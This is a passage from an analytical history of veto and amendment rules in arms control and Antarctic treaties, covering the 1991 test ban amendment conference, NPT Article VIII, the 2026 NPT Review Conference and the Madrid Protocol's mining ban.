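Ali Alatas of Indonesia chaired the conference, which met in New York, probably from 7 to 18 January 1991. Those dates are in the title of the conference's own report, the United Nations' *Amendment Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1991), and match the ones the General Assembly had recommended. The UNIDIR history gives 4 to 18 January, which is less likely because 4 January was a Friday.

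The delegates heard from Greenpeace, physicians' groups, campaigners from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and representatives of indigenous peoples affected by the tests. Before the conference, police had arrested 750 people in a mass trespass at the Nevada test site. The press paid little attention to any of this because war in the Persian Gulf was about to begin.

Britain and the United States were certain to vote against the amendment and so block it. Its sponsors therefore sought a decision they could win, proposing that Alatas continue consultations and perhaps recall the conference later. A minister told the House of Lords in February that the decision acknowledged the complexity of a comprehensive ban and mentioned resuming work "at an appropriate time" (Hansard). The decision passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, mostly from NATO members. Because continuing talks is a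 procedural matter, the founders' veto did not apply, and the two opposing votes counted the same as any others.

With just under 120 parties, an amendment would have needed about 60 votes, including those of all three founders. The motion received 74, which would be a majority of any membership up to 147, so the comparison does not depend on the exact number of parties. The vote alone does not establish that a majority of the parties supported a complete test ban and that two states stopped it.

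The conclusion may well be true, but the vote does not establish it. A government that voted to continue the talks took on no obligation, and could do so to please its allies or avoid an argument. But a vote for the amendment would have been a step towards giving up underground tests permanently and accepting the inspections in the protocol. Abstentions are also hard to interpret, since some NATO members that favoured a test ban in principle may have seen no point in annoying Washington over a procedural motion.

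India shows how far the two positions can differ. It had called for an end to testing since 1954, and in December 1991 it voted for the General Assembly resolution supporting the amendment conference. When negotiators finished a comprehensive treaty in 1996, India rejected the text and blocked agreement on it.

The sponsors went back to the Assembly repeatedly to keep the conference on the agenda.

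| Date | Body and decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1989 | General Assembly recommends conference dates | 127 | 2 | 22 |
| January 1991 | Conference authorises further consultations | 74 | 2 | 19 |
| December 1991 | General Assembly supports the conference's work | 110 | 2 | 35 |
| December 1994 | General Assembly notes plans for another special meeting | 116 | 4 | 49 |

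The conference figures are lower because only parties to the treaty could vote there. In the Assembly, where every UN member votes, the number of abstentions more than doubled in five years. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1991) shows that the Soviet Union voted in favour a few weeks before it ceased to exist. It also lists abstentions by Australia and New Zealand, which had both campaigned against French testing in the Pacific. Evidently, some governments supported a test ban but not this way of getting one. By the time of the last vote in the table, governments had been negotiating a separate treaty in Geneva for almost a year, and the UN General Assembly (1994) was still asking whether resuming the conference would be feasible.

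### Did the blocked amendment help to bring about the 1996 treaty?

Johnson thinks the conference was of some use. In the UNIDIR history she calls the option of recalling it a "useful lever", with which Alatas and his allies kept up pressure on the nuclear powers over the next few years. Having coordinated Greenpeace's test ban campaign from 1988 to 1992, she was well placed to judge but also had a stake in the answer.

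The conference could plausibly have put pressure on the United States and Britain. As long as it could meet again, they faced the prospect of more meetings at which they would be almost alone. They preferred to argue that a different forum suited the subject better, but this became awkward to repeat while they refused to negotiate in any forum. The verification research that campaigners presented in New York helped diplomats answer the claim that nobody could police a complete ban.

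But the changes that made negotiations possible had other causes, and Johnson himself gives those the most weight. In February 1989, two explosions in Kazakhstan released radioactive material, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov turned the anger over them into a mass movement that forced Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, before the conference met, and Gorbachev announced a second moratorium in October 1991.

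France, which was not a party to the treaty, followed with a pause in nuclear testing in April 1992. President François Mitterrand's Socialists had just done badly in regional elections, in which the Greens, who had made a test ban a priority, won almost 15% of the vote. Greenpeace had also published evidence of radioactive contamination near the French test site in the Pacific. Mitterrand may have expected the other nuclear powers to go on testing, which would have allowed France to resume after taking credit for the pause.

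Congress imposed the American moratorium against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush, who would have cast the American veto. Senator Mark Hatfield and his allies attached a nine-month pause in testing to a spending bill for energy and water projects, along with a requirement to seek a comprehensive treaty by September 1996. The French announcement helped Hatfield find 53 co-sponsors. The Senate passed the measure by 55 votes to 40 and the House by 224 to 151. Bush called the limits on testing "highly objectionable", but he could not reject them without vetoing the whole bill, which also contained money for Texas and other states that mattered to him in the coming election. He signed it in October 1992.

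Article II allowed Britain to block a ban on underground testing for as long as it liked, but its veto gave it no power over American law. When Congress closed the Nevada site for nine months, Britain had already placed a device in a shaft there and could not prevent the closure.

The campaigners also had better leverage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its parties had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, and the Western nuclear powers badly wanted to make it permanent. States without nuclear weapons could make their support depend on progress towards a test ban. Like the opponents of the Security Council veto, they had nothing comparable to withhold at the amendment conference.

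The amendment campaign seems to deserve a small share of the credit. It sustained a demand in the years when the American and British governments were most hostile to it, and some of the campaign's supporting governments also pressed the point at the Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews. There is no good evidence that the campaign changed either opposing government's position. Without the conference, the Kazakh protests, the French elections and the American spending bill would probably have happened much as they did.

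### A separate treaty instead of an amendment

The formal negotiations ran from January 1994 to September 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva. The clear advantage of a new treaty was that France and China could help write it and then join it. An amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty would have left both free to test.

Negotiators still faced vetoes after moving to Geneva, because the Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus and any member can block a text. India blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty there. Its supporters needed only a forum that would open the text for signature, so they took it to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the Assembly adopted it overwhelmingly. The sponsors of the 1991 amendment had no similar alternative, since only a conference under Article II could change the Partial Test Ban Treaty for all its parties.

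The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can bind only states that ratify it, and it cannot take effect until all 44 of its named states have done so. The proposed amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty would have been much stronger in this respect. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) lists India, Pakistan, Egypt, Iran and Israel among the signatories, and all five later became parties. They are also among the nine named states whose ratifications of the newer treaty are still missing. If the three Original Parties and a majority of the others had ratified the amendment, it would have prohibited underground tests by these five countries unless they withdrew from the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

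That outcome was never close to happening, and some of the five might well have withdrawn. But the same clause that let two governments stop the amendment would also have let the three founders, together with about half of the other parties, impose a complete test ban on the rest. In 1991 the United States and Britain wanted to continue testing, so they had no reason to use that power. By September 1996 all three founders had accepted a comprehensive ban, but they chose to pursue it through a treaty that allowed dozens of other states to keep it from taking effect.

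## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a veto for nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA Board

The sponsors of the 1991 test ban amendment needed the consent of three founders but had the support of only one. Amending the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would require the consent of as many as 35 particular states. The treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, sets no date by which the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China must give up their nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire any, and all parties promise to negotiate on disarmament.

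### The rule in Article VIII

The first paragraph of Article VIII repeats the test ban's procedure almost word for word. The same three depositary governments must convene a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still legally disputed. Sixty-four parties could therefore force a conference that the nuclear powers did not want.

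The second paragraph is much stricter than its model. According to the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, which today means 96. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that belongs to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the day the depositaries circulate the proposal. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and its 35-state Board supervises that work.

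The clause requires these states to vote for an amendment, so a Board member that abstains or sends no delegation blocks it. Absence is common at the treaty's meetings. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states attended this year's conference, which means about 60 parties did not.

The same states must then ratify the amendment. It enters into force once a majority of the parties have ratified it, including all the nuclear-weapon states and all the parties that were on the IAEA Board when the amendment was circulated. The treaty sets no deadline for ratification.

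The five nuclear-weapon states normally hold five of the Board's 35 seats, so there are 35 veto holders if every Board member belongs to the treaty. Each seat held by a state outside the treaty lowers that number by one. India and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty, have both served on the Board. If close to 35 veto holders decided independently, even a popular amendment would almost certainly fail.

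Board membership changes every year, but the list of states that can veto a given amendment is fixed on the day the depositaries circulate the proposal. A non-nuclear state that leaves the Board a month later keeps its veto until it ratifies the amendment, perhaps for decades, while one that joins after that day gets none. Since the treaty does not say how quickly the depositaries must circulate a text, they have some influence over which non-nuclear states can block it. The five nuclear-weapon states can block it regardless of the timing.

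Unlike an amendment to the test ban treaty, an amendment under Article VIII binds only the parties that ratify it, and the old text continues to bind the others until they do. However, no amendment can enter into force until every veto holder has ratified it, so only parties without a veto can stay outside one that is in force. A new duty to disarm would therefore bind all five nuclear-weapon states or none of them, while up to 95 parties without a veto could decline it.

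### How the Board came into the clause

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which they co-chaired in Geneva. Their drafts of the amendment clause changed a good deal in less than three years.

| Draft | Whose consent an amendment needs, besides a majority | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| American, August 1965 | No amendment clause | – |
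| Soviet, September 1965 | All parties possessing nuclear weapons | All parties |
| Joint, August 1967 | Nuclear-weapon states and parties on the IAEA Board | All parties |
| Joint, January 1968, and final treaty | Nuclear-weapon states and parties on the IAEA Board | Parties that ratify it |

The Soviet draft of 1965 followed the amendment rule in the test ban treaty but gave the veto to nuclear-weapon states as a class instead of to three named states. Read literally, it would have given a veto to any party that built a bomb later. The joint draft of August 1967 limited the class to states that had nuclear weapons before a cut-off date and extended the veto to parties on the IAEA Board.

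Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat, reports in his history of the negotiations, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), that the two drafting governments gave no reason in the debates in Geneva or at the UN for giving members of the IAEA Board a veto, and that no other government asked why. He supposes that they received it because the IAEA would have so much to do with carrying out the treaty. He also thinks that a state serving on the Board when an amendment was proposed would be well placed to judge its merits.

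American diplomatic papers don't settle the matter. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which embassies delivered to other governments with the August draft, describes the rule but doesn't explain it. A telegram from the State Department to the American mission at NATO is a little more revealing. It proposes that the same group of states, meaning the nuclear-weapon states and the non-nuclear parties on the Board, form a commission to prepare each conference to review the treaty. The proposal was not adopted, but it suggests that American officials saw the Board as a convenient steering group because it was small and already included non-nuclear countries.

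The Board's veto may also have been meant to protect non-nuclear states, though no document confirms this. Under the August 1967 draft, an amendment would have bound every party, including those that voted against it. Without the Board's veto, the nuclear powers and a bare majority could have imposed new duties on non-nuclear states that objected. The veto would have let non-nuclear states on the Board block such an amendment on behalf of the rest.

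If that was the purpose, it disappeared within five months. On 19 October 1967 Romania proposed that an amendment should bind only the states that ratified it. Its delegate argued that the majority method abandoned the essential legal rule that states must agree to any international obligation, and exposed the parties to unforeseeable risks. Other members of the committee supported Romania, and the two chairmen put the change into their draft of 18 January 1968 but left the vetoes in place.

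Only the United Arab Republic wanted to restore the earlier rule. Its delegate said he could hardly imagine so important a treaty giving states different obligations. He did not mind the vetoes, which he called a sort of guarantee that only the most generally acceptable amendments would have a chance of being adopted.

Other states disliked the amendment conditions. Argentina's delegate thought them too rigid for a technology still at the beginning of its development. Dahomey, now Benin, said that a nuclear veto would be legitimate in a treaty that mainly concerned the nuclear powers, such as a test ban, but not in one that "in the first instance binds the non-nuclear countries". Cuba and Tanzania also expressed concern, and both voted against the treaty when the General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The country list the IAEA printed with the treaty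 shows that Argentina abstained. Dahomey is not listed among the opponents, abstainers or absentees, so it evidently voted in favour.

Dahomey's distinction is sound. A state that would have to stop its own tests has an obvious interest in the wording of a test ban. It is harder to see why Britain should have a veto over changes to a promise that Nigeria has made and Britain has not. Romania's amendment partly met this objection by ensuring that Nigeria cannot acquire a new duty against its will, but Britain can still block changes to Nigeria's existing duty.

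Shaker thought it unfortunate that the final text combined the vetoes with Romania's rule, which let each state decide for itself whether to be bound by an amendment. He would have accepted either without the other, but he preferred a treaty with the vetoes in which amendments bound everyone, because all parties would then have the same obligations. His criticism seems right, because Romania's rule already protected every state from new duties.

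In *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, the former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999) describes the amendment procedure as deliberately difficult. He says the drafters, Washington and Moscow, considered the rules for amendment and review essential to the treaty's strength. They wanted the treaty to be open to change in principle but did not want governments to reopen the bargain every few years.

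### The cut-off date and the duties that depend on it

The treaty's most important definition is in Article IX(3), among the provisions on signature and ratification. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. That date had passed almost eight months before the two chairmen presented their draft, so no government could rush to qualify. The State Department called the date appropriate because the General Assembly had appealed to all states late in 1966 to do nothing that might spread nuclear weapons or hamper a treaty. The main aim was to stop the number of nuclear-weapon states from growing.

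China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and France had tested before that, so both qualified as nuclear-weapon states, although neither wanted to join the treaty. Both joined in 1992, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2019*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, records that they entered as nuclear-weapon states. They thereby acquired vetoes over amendments to a text they had declined to support in 1968. The number of nuclear-weapon states with a veto rose from three to five without an amendment or anyone's permission, because the drafters had defined the class to include both countries.

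No other state can join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. India exploded a device in 1974 and tested again in 1998, Pakistan also tested in 1998, and Israel has never signed the treaty. All three could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons. South Africa, which had built a few devices but never exploded one, gave them up and joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons, but if it is still a party to the treaty, it is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state.

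A state's duties depend on whether the treaty counts it as a nuclear-weapon state. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them, but they do not promise to stop building their own. Under Articles II and III, non-nuclear parties promise not to receive, make or seek help in making such weapons, and must accept IAEA inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities, which the treaty does not require of nuclear-weapon states.

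Article VI was supposed to offset this imbalance. It obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but the drafters deliberately left out specific measures and a deadline. According to Timerbaev, Romania wanted to require the nuclear powers to take concrete steps within five years, but the Soviet Union told its allies that this would wreck cooperation on the treaty. Both drafting governments also opposed listing specific measures.

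Adding to Article VI what those governments kept out in 1968, changing the cut-off date, or making inspections compulsory for the five nuclear-weapon states would now require all five to ratify the change. The cut-off date determines which states have a permanent veto, and those states can use the veto to keep the date as it is. Under Article VIII, as under Article 108 of the UN Charter, states with a veto can also block any amendment that would remove it.

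### A veto against loosening the ban

The same rule also stops a majority from weakening the treaty, which was another of the drafters' worries. In December 1966 the Soviet Union proposed that review conferences have a stated aim of not weakening the parties' obligations. Timerbaev explains that Moscow feared a conference might reconsider the basic promises. Its main concern was West Germany. Foreign Minister Gromyko later told the Soviet leadership that the treaty would have meaning only if West Germany and states with similar industries took part. A clause that let a majority permit new nuclear powers would have been of little use to Moscow or Poland.

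This reading of the veto also better explains why Board members have one. Thirty of the 35 veto holders are non-nuclear states, so the nuclear powers cannot amend the treaty with the support of only a bare majority, as the founders of the test ban can. If all five agreed to let themselves sell warheads to their allies, a single non-nuclear Board member could block the change to Article I.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto any amendment, whereas a non-nuclear state such as Peru can do so only if it is on the Board on the date the amendment is circulated. The non-nuclear vetoes can also block changes that most non-nuclear states want. A proposal to set a date for disarmament would need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, and any of their allies on the Board could still block it.

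Romania's rule already gives some protection against amendments that loosen the treaty. If an amendment allowed new nuclear powers and Peru did not ratify it, Peru could still hold the states that did to their original promise. But a legal claim would do little to protect Peru from a neighbour that had built a bomb, so being able to stop the amendment is much better. Still, a government that wants nuclear weapons has easier routes than getting 96 states to approve an amendment, such as withdrawing under Article X(1) on much the same terms as from the test ban treaty.

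The argument that the veto is a safeguard therefore depends on whether a majority would ever vote to allow new nuclear states. No such majority has appeared since 1970. The large organised groups of non-nuclear states have wanted stricter duties for the nuclear powers, and the veto protects only existing privileges against those proposals. The United States, itself a nuclear-weapon state, applied the most serious pressure for an exception to the rules, on behalf of India.

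### Changes without an amendment

The treaty has never been amended, but states have changed many of the arrangements around it. VCDNP describes it as a framework treaty, whose parties had to settle the details of implementation in later agreements.

Inspections are the best example of a change made without amending the treaty, because Article III leaves the terms of inspection to a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA. After the 1991 war against Iraq, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that their routine visits had missed. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and lets them into more places, including sites it has not declared.

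The protocol is voluntary. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts 144 states with one in force and 12 more that have signed but not ratified. At least 47 parties to the treaty therefore have no protocol in force. An amendment would hardly have done better, since it too would have bound only the states that ratified it, and it could not have taken effect for any of them until every Board member had ratified it. Under the August 1967 draft, an amendment with the Board's consent could have made the stricter inspections compulsory for every non-nuclear party.

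The parties also decided in 1995 how long the treaty would last, under a clause that gives nobody a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted a permanent treaty. Italy and Switzerland asked for a limited term, and Shaker cites a report that West Germany preferred five or ten years. The Swiss government wrote that non-nuclear states could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers achieved nothing on disarmament. The resulting Article X(2) required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not end the treaty outright.

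On 11 May 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, binding even any that would have preferred a shorter extension. In return, the nuclear powers reaffirmed that they would seek to eliminate their arsenals, and the conference adopted a resolution on the Middle East. These political commitments added no new treaty duties. The extension was the only decision about the treaty's future that a simple majority could make, and the parties could make it only once. If they had chosen a series of fixed periods, they might have kept some of the leverage that had helped to produce the test ban negotiations.

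India presented the opposite problem because it had nuclear weapons but the treaty could not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. American records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* document Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's opposition during the negotiations. In 1968, India told the General Assembly that a 25-year term would legitimise an unrestricted build-up by the existing nuclear powers. To admit India as a nuclear-weapon state, the parties would have to amend Article IX(3), and Pakistan would then demand the same status.

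Some arms control specialists have instead suggested a separate protocol in which India, Pakistan and Israel would accept duties similar to those of the five nuclear-weapon states without receiving their legal status. India obtained a narrower concession in 2008. After an American campaign, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, exempted India from its own rule against nuclear trade with states that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. Article III(2) of the treaty requires inspections only of the material and equipment supplied, and India had agreed to open its civilian plants to inspection. India's legal status did not change, but it gained access to foreign reactors and fuel, which mattered more to it in practice.

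The group decides by consensus, so each exporting country in it could have blocked the exemption. Non-nuclear states outside the group had no say, although those on the IAEA Board could each have vetoed a treaty amendment under Article VIII. That veto lets them block changes to the treaty's text, but it does not let them stop a smaller group from changing the practice around it.

Non-nuclear states tried to avoid the veto with the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, possess or use these weapons. Its supporters negotiated it as a separate agreement, so the nuclear powers could not block it, but it does not bind them either. It entered into force in 2021 and by April 2026 had 95 signatories and 74 ratifications, none of them from a state with nuclear weapons.

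In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, more than the 96 votes needed to adopt an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at a conference. But only 74 have ratified it, and an NPT amendment would need 96 ratifications to enter into force even if no state had a veto. The founders' veto is therefore not the only obstacle to a general ban, though it does explain why supporters chose a separate treaty. That treaty adds little to what they had already promised under the NPT and places no new obligations on the five nuclear-weapon states.

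### Reinterpretation and the 2026 Review Conference

Parties can also change what a treaty requires in practice by agreeing on what its words mean. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement among the parties about its meaning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties would most naturally reach such an agreement at the review conferences they hold about every five years.

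Whether the treaty allows nuclear sharing is one question they could answer. The United States stations nuclear weapons in several allied countries, whose aircraft would help to deliver them in a war. During the treaty negotiations, the Americans showed the Soviet Union and other key governments their interpretation of the text. Under this interpretation, the treaty allowed such deployments as long as no weapons changed hands, and would no longer apply once a decision was made to go to war. Shaker notes that none of those governments objected. But Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, argues that the text, the negotiating record and later practice leave it deeply ambiguous whether Articles I and II allow nuclear sharing at all.

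The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 did not clear this up. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an eyewitness account of the last day, reports that the final draft dropped the paragraph on nuclear sharing and weakened a plan for the nuclear-weapon states to report regularly on what they had done to carry out the treaty. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite quarrelling about testing and arms build-ups, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

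The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute about Iran, whose nuclear facilities the United States and Israel had attacked. The Americans insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision, so neither government had to block it formally.

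It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement on a substantive final document, which the parties last reached in 2010. In 2015 the United States had objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that it occupied.

Requiring consensus gives every participant an equal veto, Iran as much as the United States. This veto is only a custom, however, because the rules of procedure have allowed votes on matters of substance since 1975, as Potter and Bidgood (2025) point out in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. A majority could therefore adopt a final document over the objections of the nuclear powers, and it might carry some political weight. But it would do little to reinterpret the treaty, because if the United States or Russia had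 voted against the document, it could hardly count as an agreement among the parties on what the treaty means.

The next review conference will meet in 2031. The day before this year's conference ended, the Netherlands and several other states proposed bringing the next one forward to 2030, but that also failed for lack of consensus.

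## The Antarctic Treaty: a veto that later members can earn

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed in Washington on 1 December 1959, reserves the veto for a class of states that later members can join by doing enough research in Antarctica. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its permanent vetoes to nuclear-weapon states, a class that closed on 1 January 1967.

The treaty covers the area south of latitude 60°S. It bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, and it guarantees freedom of research. Seven of the signatories (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) claim parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlap. Japan and others recognise none of them. Article IV leaves all these positions as they were and forbids new claims while the treaty lasts.

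### How a state gets a vote

The founders were the twelve countries that had worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, and then accepted an American invitation to negotiate. Article IX (reprinted in Britain's *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*) gives them a permanent place at the meetings that govern the continent. A state that joins later has a place only "during such time as" it shows its interest through substantial scientific research, such as by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

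States with a place at the meetings are called consultative parties. Only they may take decisions and send inspectors to other countries' stations. A measure takes effect when all the consultative parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved it, so each of them has a veto over everyday rules as well as amendments. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) counts 58 parties to the treaty, 29 of them consultative.

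Seventeen of the 29 consultative parties earned their status after 1959. Poland was the first, in 1977, sixteen years after it joined the treaty. India joined on 19 August 1983 and became a consultative party 24 days later, on 12 September, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties*. China followed in 1985 and has the same veto as the United States.

A country that has done the research still needs the approval of the existing consultative parties. Under a procedure from 2005, it sends evidence of its scientific work to the United States, the treaty's depositary, which circulates it to those parties. They decide by consensus at their next meeting, so any veto holder can keep out a new one. *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016), a study of the test, points out that they have no agreed criteria for deciding. France and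 China needed no such approval when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The words "during such time as" suggest that a later member could lose its vote if its research stopped. But the treaty contains no procedure for checking whether it has, and the parties have never agreed on one. Since they decide by consensus, a member would have to agree to lose its own vote.

### Amendment under Article XII

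The consultative parties can amend the treaty at any time if all of them agree, and the amendment enters into force when all of them have ratified it. Each has a veto at both steps, as the three founders of the test ban do.

The other parties have no vote on such an amendment. Once it is in force, they have two years to ratify it, and a party that doesn't is treated as having withdrawn from the treaty. If the consultative parties changed the inspection rules and Denmark, a party without a vote since 1965, did nothing, the default rule would leave Denmark under the old text, and a clause like the test ban's would bind it to the new one. Article XII would instead treat Denmark as having withdrawn after two years. A single set of rules is a sensible aim for a shared territory, but only the parties without a vote risk losing their membership when the rules change.

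Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force, Article XII has also allowed any consultative party to demand a conference of all the parties to review the treaty. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties represented, as long as that includes a majority of the consultative parties. There are 29 consultative parties, so an amendment could pass with 14 of them opposed.

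The easier majority applies only to adoption. Every consultative party must still ratify the amendment, so any of the 14 that lost the vote could block it by not ratifying. In return, if the amendment has not entered into force two years after the depositary sends it to the parties, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. The treaty has no other provision for voluntary withdrawal.

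### The mining convention that two governments refused

The 1959 treaty does not mention mining. After six years of negotiation, thirty-three states concluded a separate agreement on it in Wellington on 2 June 1988 (*Death of a Treaty*). The convention set rules for prospecting, exploration and extraction. Its preamble envisaged mining open to every interested state that accepted the rules, with some allowance for developing countries (International Environmental Agreements Database, *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*).

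On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister announced that his cabinet had decided not to sign and that Australia would instead seek a general agreement to protect the Antarctic environment (Hawke, 1989, *Transcript of Joint News Conference*). Two oil spills earlier that year, from an Argentine supply ship off the Antarctic Peninsula and from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska, had made drilling near ice look less manageable than it had in Wellington. France shared Australia's objections.

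The two refusals were enough to stop the convention. Papers Past's *Crusader claims Ice support*, a New Zealand press report from June 1989, explained that the convention could not take effect if Australia and France, two of the seven states with territorial claims, failed to sign by November. The refusals worked much like a veto under Article XII, although the convention was a new treaty with its own conditions for entry into force.

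In remarks in the official archive PM Transcripts, Hawke rejected the idea of signing the convention with a reservation that Australia would veto any mining, and called it more straightforward to say that there should be none. Refusing to sign was also safer because it required only one decision by one government. A veto within the convention would have depended on every later Australian government using it, perhaps against a project that promised a good deal of money.

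### Why the refusals led to a ban

Australia and France could keep the convention from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, but they could not impose a ban. A binding ban would need the consent of the other consultative parties, some of which still wanted the convention. The British government told Parliament in July 1989 that it intended to ratify and would consider further environmental measures "but not at the expense of the convention" (Hansard (1989)).

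A moratorium already prevented mining, which helped the two governments. An Australian government statement in PM Transcripts describes it as lasting until the convention's "timely entry into force". While the convention was blocked, nobody could mine under it, and the moratorium remained in place. But the moratorium's legal basis was weak, because after a few years a government could argue that entry into force would no longer be timely. Australia therefore wanted to strengthen the moratorium while negotiating something permanent.

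States that preferred regulated mining to a ban could no longer get it. They could either accept a ban or rely on a moratorium of doubtful duration on a continent where seven states claimed territory. A veto favours whoever benefits when the parties fail to agree. In Antarctica it favoured the opponents of mining, just as it favoured those who wanted to continue testing at the test ban conference of January 1991.

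Australia and France then relied on persuasion. In August 1989 they launched a joint proposal to ban mining and make the continent a nature reserve (Hawke, 1990, *Statement by the Prime Minister Antarctic Policy*). Belgium and Italy supported it. Germany and Japan came to support it before the talks in Madrid in April 1991, according to a statement by Hawke (PM Transcripts, 1991), and Britain also accepted the draft. Blay, an Australian legal scholar, calls it ironic that the ban originated in a convention that permitted mining.

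### The American objection

By June 1991 only the United States still opposed the new agreement. The 26 consultative parties had planned to sign it in Madrid on the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's entry into force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica* reported that the other 25 were ready and that the United States forced a postponement. The chief U.S. delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said his government needed more time.

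A British minister told Parliament that most parties accepted the draft and four of its annexes, but that they had failed to agree on the article about review, and the Americans wanted longer to consider how a mining ban could be amended (Hansard 1991). The draft required every consultative party to agree to any later change, and the United States evidently did not want a single state to be able to keep the ban in place for ever.

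President Bush announced on 3 July that the United States would sign, accepting an alternative to the American proposal for lifting the ban (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991)). Hawke said the next day that the compromise concerned the circumstances in which a party could withdraw (PM Transcripts (1991)). The parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October. "We have a better agreement for having delayed," the American delegate Tucker Scully told the Los Angeles Times (1991). The delay had produced a way to withdraw, which made the agreement better for a government that wanted to keep the option of mining.

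### Article 25 of the Madrid Protocol

Article 7 of the Protocol is a single sentence that prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Article 25 makes that sentence very hard to change. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), provides two ways to amend it.

The Protocol can be amended in two ways. Under the ordinary procedure of the 1959 treaty, all the consultative parties must agree to an amendment and then ratify it. From January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, any consultative party may also demand a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the Protocol's parties, provided the majority includes three quarters of the states that were consultative parties when the Protocol was adopted in 1991. The amendment enters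 into force when three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.

| Amendment route | Who must adopt | Who must ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 treaty, at any time | All consultative parties | All consultative parties |
| 1959 treaty, review conference (since June 1991) | Majority of parties represented, including a majority of consultative parties | All consultative parties |
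| Madrid Protocol, at any time | All consultative parties | All consultative parties |
| Madrid Protocol, review conference (from January 2048) | Majority of parties, including three quarters of the 26 consultative parties of 1991 | Three quarters of consultative parties, including all 26 of 1991 |

Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia became consultative parties after 1991. Each can now veto an amendment to the mining ban, but none will be able to at a review conference after 2048, although Belgium and Uruguay will. The requirement for ratification by three quarters of the current consultative parties will not let the newcomers block an amendment either, because 26 ratifications satisfy it until there are at least 35 consultative parties. A country can still earn a veto over amendments to the 1959 treaty, but only states that were consultative parties in October 1991 have a lasting veto over the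 mining ban.

Article 25 adds a condition that applies only to mining. An amendment to Article 7, the mining ban, proposed at a review conference must include binding rules for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what terms, and those rules must safeguard the interests of states with territorial claims. The parties would therefore have to negotiate something like the 1988 convention again before they could lift the ban this way.

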